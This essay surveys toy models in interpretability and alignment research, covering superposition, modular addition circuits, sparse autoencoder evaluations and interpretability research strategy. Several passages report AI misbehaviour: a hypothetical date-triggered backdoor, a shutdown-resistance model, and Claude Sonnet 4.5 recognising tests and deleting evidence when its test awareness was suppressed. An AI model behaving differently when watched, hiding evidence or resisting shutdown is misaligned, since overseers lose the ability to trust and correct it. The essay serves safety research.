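- An explanation that appeals to a symmetry isn't incomplete just because it doesn't explain why so many systems have that symmetry.

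*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers that they were explaining a pattern across many fluids and never meant the grid to explain the water in a particular pipe. It adds that without the renormalization argument, the match between grid and water might be only "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail".

Lange seems right about the common feature, but nobody could find it by comparing a hexagonal grid with a glass of water, so someone has to do the calculation that Batterman and Rice ask for. Lange's last objection is convincing for fluids, because people can check the grid against a real pipe and leave the deeper question for later. Alignment researchers can't make that check when their toy problem represents a machine that nobody has built, so they have to rely entirely on the argument that the differences are irrelevant.

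### Arguments of this kind in alignment

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues want to build such an argument for neural networks. They would simplify a network in rounds, as physicists simplify a magnet, and prove that changes confined to the discarded details can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Current tools for interpreting networks give no such guarantee about what they miss.

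So far this is a plan. Distance determines which spins in a magnet belong in a block, but in a network several measures could take its place, such as how much a pattern of internal activity varies or how long a stretch of text it tracks, and these may give different groupings. Greenspan and colleagues also see "no fundamental reason" why networks should have fixed points. They want to start with a toy model trained on artificial data whose structure they know, much as earlier researchers used small models to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

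They also warn about details that physicists call *dangerously irrelevant*, which shrink from round to round but still affect large-scale behaviour. The date check in Hilton's imagined model, which misbehaves only in 2032, could be one. It would have almost no effect on what the model does today, so a method that ranked features by their usual effect would discard it. To keep it, researchers would have to include the misbehaviour in what they want to preserve, and they might not know about that misbehaviour.

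The Alignment Research Center's result on wide random networks comes closest to the kind of reason physicists have for ignoring details. Wu and colleagues describe how the error from the details they discard shrinks as the network gets wider. For example, if a neuron adds up 256 independent terms of equal size, the total is one-sixteenth as skewed as a single term. But the argument needs random weights, and training makes the weights depend on each other, so the argument no longer applies once a network has learned something worth worrying about.

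Researchers can more often make a weaker argument, which shows in which direction an omission pushes the answer. The rough count of boundaries on a grid includes too many of them, so the true transition can't be below 1.82 *J*/*k*, and this can be known without Onsager's result. Similarly, in prover-estimator debate, an honest prover may lose if real arguments turn out to be unstable, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Developers can know this without knowing how many real arguments are stable.

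The three-step shutdown model leaves out instructions, which make language models resist shutdown less, and impostors, who give an agent a reason to resist more. Because these omissions bias its prediction in opposite directions, we can't treat it as an upper or lower bound on how much a real system will resist.

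## Testing whether the mechanism occurs in real systems

When nobody can prove that a toy problem's omissions are harmless, researchers can sometimes look for its mechanism in the real system. They can do this in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, because anyone with the network's weights can inspect those computations.

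### Two features in one dimension

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible explanation, called *superposition*. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French, and networks seem to represent many features as directions in their internal activity. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer stores more features than that, so some directions overlap and reading one feature picks up a little of the others.

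Their toy model squeezes a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h*, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The columns of *W* are the features' directions, and *b* is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on the more important features.

Suppose a network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number *h*. It can set *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and rebuild the features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, *h* is 1, and the ReLU removes the −1 that would otherwise appear for the second. The method fails only when both are active, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. A network that stores only one feature is wrong whenever the other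 is active, which is 5% of inputs.

When sharing fails, it gets both features wrong, so its average total squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this example and shows that sharing has the lower error whenever each feature is active less than half the time. Sharing needs the ReLU, because a purely linear readout never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

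Trained networks behaved similarly. With five features in two dimensions, a network whose features were always active stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

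Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalise to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry, which seemed "too elegant to be true".

### Pentagons, clusters and rings

The doubts about the toy model's geometry were justified, because related features in language models cluster together instead of spreading out, and the months of the year form a ring. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) suspected that the mismatch came from the toy model's assumption that features are mostly independent. They kept the network but replaced its inputs with data from Wikipedia. Each feature was one of 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of those words appeared in a passage.

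Words in real text are correlated. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, a passage containing "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" also appears, which is often correct. Overlap can therefore help, whereas in the original toy model it mostly created noise for the network to remove. When the network had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, it produced clusters of related words. It also arranged the months in a ring.

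In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues produced both geometries from one design, using 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten it used opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, and found that the network put them side by side when it had no room to make them perpendicular. But the correlations they used were much simpler than those in real text.

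Language models contain opposite pairs, which seems at first to support the toy model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In GPT-2 and Gemma, most of the features active more than 30% of the time had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction.

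These features are common, however, whereas the toy model pairs rare ones. The pairs more likely arise because an autoencoder of this kind can't give a feature a negative value, so it needs two features to describe one quantity that can be positive or negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative values. They therefore seem to come from the autoencoder, not from two concepts sharing a dimension.

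Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested how evenly real features spread out. If a layer with *d* dimensions stores *F* features, the average squared interference between them, after scaling, can't be less than (*F* − *d*)/(*d*(*F* − 1)). Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions reach this minimum, which is 3/8. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum without any training, although people had taken closeness to it as a sign that training finds efficient arrangements.

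All 40 matrices measured from published autoencoders and models were further from the minimum than random directions, by about 0.5% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model were within 0.7% of random directions. So what the model learns makes its features less evenly spread, the opposite of what one would expect from the pentagons.

The evidence for superposition itself is better, but less direct than people often assume. Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence, because they can arise in other ways. A network may store features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, or two features may land on the same neuron by chance early in training, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

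A numerical prediction held up somewhat better. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a toy model to predict that when superposition is strong, the part of a model's error due to limited width should halve each time the width doubles. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 instead of the predicted 1, so doubling the width leaves about 53% of that error instead of 50%. But the supporting measurements of overlap cover only the models' output layer and treat every token as a feature, so they provide little evidence about the intermediate layers.

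### Adding on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network memorised its training examples first and only much later learned to answer new ones. By studying its weights, they found that it had learned to place numbers on circles, like hours on a clock face, and to add them by rotation. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the network can combine the positions of *a* and *b* using a school identity:

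cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.

With the matching identity for sines, the network can then give each possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer. An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 on a dial that goes round once in 113 steps, but it scores −0.97 on a dial that turns 52 times as fast. The network adds up the scores from several dials at different speeds, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others.

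This was one of the most complete explanations yet of a trained network. But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks sometimes solve the task another way, which they called the Pizza algorithm. These networks average the two positions and work from the midpoint, instead of multiplying cosines and sines.

A 12-hour clock shows the difference. On it, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, 87% of the way out from the centre, and doubling its angle gives 4. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but only half-way out. 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network that averages should therefore be less confident about numbers far apart on its dial and must rely on other dials for them, a weakness that a network using the trigonometric identity does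 not have.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. Modest changes to a network's width or attention layer were enough to switch which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several algorithms at once. The 2023 result therefore does not describe how all transformers do modular addition, even those that differ only slightly from the one it studied.

Language models learn mostly ordinary addition from text, and nobody designed them to use circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three of them represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix needs only nine values, one for the line and two for each circle, yet in some layers the helix for the sum fitted the model's activity better than a general-purpose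 description with 27 dimensions. In one model, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for *a* + *b* from those for *a* and *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

Researchers at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

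The circles clearly carried over from the toy problem. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so a circle that repeats every 10 is a natural way to do it. The toy problem has no counterpart to the rough estimate of size, because its sums always wrap round. It also gives no reason to expect periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which fit the decimal system.

It is less clear whether language models also use the trigonometric identity. A model could also get from the circles for *a* and *b* to the circle for *a* + *b* by averaging, or by looking up the digits in a table. A table for addition modulo 113 would need 12,769 pairs, but one for last digits needs only 100, so memorising the table is much more realistic for a language model than for the toy network. The pathway in Claude looks more like a table than a rotation. A good fit to the finished helix can't by itself rule out a table,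 so the evidence that language models share the toy network's representation is much stronger than the evidence that they share its algorithm.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Networks also have to compute with the features they store. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. They built it to test a method that splits a network's weights into meaningful parts.

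The model receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the others between −1 and 1, and has to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each. A residual connection passes *x* straight to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLU. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a network with 50 neurons could handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature adds no error when it is negative, because its ReLU is zero, and has an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average is therefore 1/6 for each ignored feature and 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100. The trained network reached a lower error, about 0.06, and treated all the features alike.

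*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traces the advantage to the residual connection. A fixed random matrix turns each feature into a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the network's output is read along the same directions. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 3%. The residual connection therefore passes on each feature plus about 3% of every other active feature, with a random sign. The target doesn't include these extra contributions, so the neurons have to correct for them. Their real task is ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* is a table of the overlaps.

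Bhagat and colleagues then had to find out whether *M* was a nuisance or the source of the advantage:

1. They trained a plain network, with no residual connection, on ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*. It behaved like the original.
2. They replaced *M* with a table of random numbers. The network still beat the obvious strategy.
3. They made *M* smaller. The advantage shrank almost in proportion, and at zero it was gone.
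4. They took a network trained with *M* and carried on training it without. Its error went straight back to the level of the obvious strategy or worse.
5. They looked at the weights. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which *M* was strongest.

The fourth step matters because Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. If so, the solution should have kept working once found. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues never fully explained how the network works. Still, the advantage disappears when *M* is removed, which is hard to reconcile with a network that has learned to compute 100 ReLUs.

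In 2026 the verdict changed again, but only for a modified version of the model. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original designers, had suggested that squared error was the wrong loss to train on. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and be wrong by 1 on another, or be wrong by 0.8 on both. The squared errors total 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so training favours ignoring a feature. If the loss uses fourth powers instead, the second total falls to 0.82 while the first stays at 1, so training favours sharing.

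In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network with squared error and with the fourth power of the error. The network still learned only half the features with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power and with every other power above 2 that they tried. The obvious strategy had 28 times as much fourth-power error as the trained network.

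They also worked out most of how it does this. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. There are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so it is easy to find 100 sets that overlap very little. To test this, they moved the activity that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tried. A network built from these sets and three adjustable numbers had only 13% more error than the trained one.

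Heimersheim worked on all three papers, so he helped overturn his own result and then found a version that holds up. The 2025 criticism of the original model is still valid, but small networks can learn to compute more functions than they have neurons without hand-designed weights.

### Checks before relying on a mechanism

Stating a prediction beforehand makes it harder to count whatever turns up as a success. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and used results from three widths to forecast how many features could be active at once in a wider network before a linear readout was bound to fail on at least one feature. They recorded a forecast of 10.79 before training the networks of width 400, then measured 10.51. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input, would have less superposition.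 Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

A prediction is also of little use if a rival mechanism would produce the same result. For example, a simple linear readout trained on a network's activity may detect "A and B" even if the network never learned to compute that combination. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random networks already contain every such pair in readable form. The right comparison is therefore a readout trained on an untrained network. Even if the original readout does better, that doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the combination. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes as expected under the proposed mechanism, as they did in the experiment with swapped neurons.

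Every toy model also contains choices made for convenience, and it makes sense to start with those that don't match real systems. The superposition model used independent features, which real text doesn't have. The measure of error is another such choice. When Borobia and colleagues trained small networks on squared error, interference was at least 18 times the minimum, but when they trained on the fourth power of the error, it stayed within 0.1% of the minimum. Language models learn to predict text using neither measure, so these results don't show which outcome to expect in a language model.

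The hardest test is to find the mechanism in a model that nobody built to show it. The circles used for addition have been found in such models, but searches for regular polytopes seem to have failed. The form of computation in superposition found in 2026 hasn't been tested this way, because it comes from a one-layer network with an artificial task. That matters less for Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's purpose, which is to try interpretability methods on a network whose workings they already know. A method that can't recover the sets of neurons in that network is unlikely to work on a language model.

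Even if a mechanism passes every check, knowing that it occurs in real systems may not reduce the danger. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions, because they hoped that people could one day list all of a network's features and so be able to say that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. Even after confirming that real networks use superposition, people would still have to find the directions without missing any that matter.

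## Measuring progress by tasks outside the toy problem

Researchers were trying to split language models' activity into features by 2021, but interest grew sharply in 2023. That May, Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for the company's other plans in interpretability. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) discussed using *dictionary learning*, the method behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to resolve it. Over the next two years, researchers built SAEs that scored better and better on the field's own metrics, but they learned little about whether they were getting closer to understanding the models.

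### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition picture is right, a layer's activity *x* is a sum of features,

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is a direction and nearly all the strengths *a* are zero for any given input. An SAE tries to recover the directions from many examples of *x*. Its encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each latent *z* a direction *d* and adds them up to rebuild the activity:

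*x*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + ….

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets how heavily. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. In a typical case, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

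Researchers hoped that each *d* would match one of the network's own features, but they couldn't check this because nobody has a list of a language model's features. They could easily count the active latents, though, and measure how much worse the model's predictions became when *x*′ replaced *x*. These two measures, which Google DeepMind called "cheap metrics" in an early progress update, became the standard scores.

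A dictionary can do well on both scores and still be wrong. Suppose a network has separate, perpendicular features for "red" and "square", each with strength 1. An SAE with these two features needs two latents to describe a red square and has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent for "red square" reconstructs the same activity exactly, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. It scores better, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

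### High scores with few of the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. The most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three in a million. Four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%.

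The SAEs found the common features but missed the rare ones. In data like these, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data without the rest. This is worrying for safety because the feature people most need to find may be rare. In Hilton's imagined model, for instance, a feature representing certainty that the year is 2032 would hardly ever be active.

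When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the best SAE design found 99.9% of them. Another design explained about 67% of the variation but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. SAEs can therefore find the features, but a fairly good reconstruction score doesn't show that they have found them.

They also trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B while keeping some parts at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 for picking out concepts, compared with 0.72. Both kinds did equally well at targeted edits of the model's behaviour. However, one of the restrictions was fairly mild, because it let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to become noticeably aligned with any feature.

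In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 100 latents from each SAE, another language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted words had activated it. Among the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for randomised models as for trained ones. They worked hardly better than chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise.

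A latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain, and random weights are enough to produce one. Heap and colleagues could still distinguish trained models from randomised ones by the variety of words their latents responded to. In later layers, latents in trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few.

### Autoencoders against linear probes

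Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To find out whether SAEs were worth the effort, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each dimension of the model's activity a weight and adds up the results. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on familiar prompts but to pick up accidental patterns. They thought a probe that used only a few SAE latents would ignore these patterns and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

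They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (tricks to get a model to comply) that weren't in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and handled further prompts of the same kind, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new ones. This was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

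Next, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction had apparently lost information that mattered mostly for new prompts. A test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown this loss.

It is hard to say how far this counts against SAEs. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. Smith and colleagues said the result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other tests had similar results.

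In the broadest study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks to test whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its score on test data. With plenty of good data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Ordinary probes often did better when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

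This study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method to compare against. A few results do favor SAEs. For example, Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

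DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025. In July of that year, Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin that he had changed his view of mechanistic interpretability from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

### Finding things nobody was looking for

SAEs did help DeepMind's team clean up its data. In an early version of the harmful-intent test, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless prompts included questions, and fixed this before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to score well by using punctuation, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found, though, that one can also spot such flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary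 probe.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives more examples. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across latents that seemed to show whether a model knows any facts about a named person or thing. By changing these latents, they could make the model invent answers about unknown names or say "I don't know" to easy questions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it, in some cases with SAEs. DeepMind's team admires this work but points out that some training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successes amounted to a clever text search.

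The team concluded that SAEs are useful when people don't know what to look for, but that people who do know are usually better off collecting examples of it and training a probe.

### Choosing a goal and a proxy task

The December 2025 post is mainly about how the team could have learned this sooner. It recommends the following procedure:

1. Name a goal that would bring people closer to being ready for very capable AI. The team calls this a North Star.
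2. Choose a proxy task on current models. If succeeding at it wouldn't make you believe that you were closer to the goal, choose another task.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. Design something new only if these fail.
4. If you don't have a proxy task yet, explore for a fixed time, which the team sets at about two weeks. Then find a task that tests what you have learned, or move on. Extend the time at most once.

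Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails the second step. A perfect reconstruction would be wonderful, but the team couldn't say what a partial reduction in error would allow anyone to do.

The fourth step allows researchers to find the task after the discovery. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin began with the open question of what training for step-by-step reasoning adds to a language model. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with the original model's word by word. The two differed sharply in only a few places, such as at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. They guessed that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered much of the reasoning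 model's advantage.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example is a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 100 invented scenarios where the model could act unethically. In one, the model has been passing a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of the scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

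Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that researchers tried to suppress this awareness by changing the model's internal activity. They recorded that activity on pairs of statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. They used the difference between the two recordings as a direction and pushed the model's activity the opposite way while it worked through the scenarios. They tried four such directions and ten from SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

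All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With some of them it began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but most produced either no misbehaviour or a rate between 1% and 5%. Ten random SAE features, applied at the same strength, produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the model wasn't misbehaving just because the researchers had disturbed it.

DeepMind's post overstates the result when it says this revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned about 8% of the time. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 attempts. The effect also depended heavily on the test. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent in a test of research sabotage and stayed at zero in a test of financial crime.

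Anthropic couldn't rule out that the directions also represented something related to good behaviour. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether to, which is unusual when models misbehave without being altered. The changes may have made it worse at reasoning.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Even with that awareness suppressed, it misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

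The experiment bears on future risk because people will want to know how a more capable model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available models to practise on. DeepMind's team also thinks the experiment supports starting with simple methods, since SAEs did no better than a direction from one pair of sentences. The system card only partly supports this. In longer tests run by an AI auditor, one SAE feature and one pair of sentences stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. Anthropic had noticed the SAE feature because it became more active on such tests during training. DeepMind's team still recommends SAEs for this kind of discovery.

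### Proxy tasks that drift from the goal

Reconstruction error was also a proxy, and a proxy task can drift from its goal in the same way. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies without writing down its intent.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, run by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, could have gone wrong in the same way. If the team had kept whichever directions produced the most misbehaviour, it might have found directions that cause misbehaviour whether or not they suppress awareness. DeepMind's post says that researchers in this position should optimise only for suppressing awareness and then measure the rate of misbehaviour.

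DeepMind's team names the goal separately from the task because the task can drift away from it. Researchers should keep asking how the two could diverge, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. These steps help only if someone notices the drift, which is easier when researchers have made a prediction that can fail. DeepMind's team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts, and learned within one project that they didn't. The team could hardly have learned this from a slightly lower reconstruction error.

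### Understanding that carries over to future AI

Another objection is that dangerous AI may be quite unlike current models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Leo Gao of OpenAI published a few days after DeepMind's post, argues that this is a reason to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. If someone fixes a program by changing settings until it runs, they can't tell when it will break again. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, so the method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

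Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. One measure is to replace a model's activity with what the researchers' explanations predict and see how much worse the model gets. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he notes that a circuit researchers found in 2022 had more than 1,500 attention channels, while recent circuits explain roughly similar behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the recent circuits come from models that his team trained to be easy to interpret, and he only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

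A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding of an AI is possible, even in principle. The commenter reasoned that an AI absorbs a great deal of the world's detail, and that to be sure of one answer about the AI, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter also didn't see why aiming only to be more reliable than other methods should count as ambitious, but agreed that many of the ambitious methods are more likely to carry over to very different AI. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because developers who train a model against a warning signal reward it for hiding that signal.

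DeepMind's team expects that, if very capable AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. If they aren't, researchers studying the newest models can adapt as those models change. The team also thinks it is hard to predict which knowledge will carry over, and that much of what ambitious researchers study won't. It wants people to judge ambitious work by the same kind of outside task, not to stop doing it. Gao mostly judges such work by how completely it explains a model, so he and the team could disagree about whether the same result was progress.

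### Discoveries with no foreseeable use

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to asking for a path to impact at all. He imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He thinks this kind of reasoning steers people away from the most important discoveries.

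In their post, the DeepMind researchers concede that this might be true and that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but they think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. They describe the two-week limit as a time to check in, after which people can deliberately decide to continue. Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, told Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising. Ngo clarified that such work could reduce the risk, but that he would rather not depend on getting lucky.

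The best evidence for Ngo's side is in DeepMind's own post. Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised a project that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent that character. They had a concrete task only after that, such as using the direction to make the model resist jailbreaks. DeepMind's post accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a proxy task. A two-week limit might also have ended the project before they found the direction.

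The post's explanation is that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to look inside new models, where there is a lot to find. That is reasonable, but it means the two-week limit is advice for people without those advantages rather than a general rule about how discoveries happen.

### The approach in 2026

In the 2026 research updates from DeepMind's group, now called the Language Model Interpretability team, Engels and others report that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. They were also surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model imitates example answers. Developers could therefore try filtering those examples. Neither result required decomposing a model into features, and neither shows whether the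 same would hold for a very different kind of AI.

The problem of models recognising tests has grown. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so scores on a proxy task that only counts such mentions could improve while the model still recognised every test.

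## Deciding whether to continue, restate or stop

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction after one of its predictions failed within a single project. Theorists rarely get such a clear result. By 2016, MIRI had done technical research full time for three years and had proved theorems about ideal reasoners. No existing AI resembled those reasoners, so a funder had to decide whether to pay for more research when nobody could test whether the theorems would make AI safer.

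### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then run by Holden Karnofsky, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found the work unusually hard to judge, so it reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has time to prove, and one was about systems that reason about programs like themselves. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would help.

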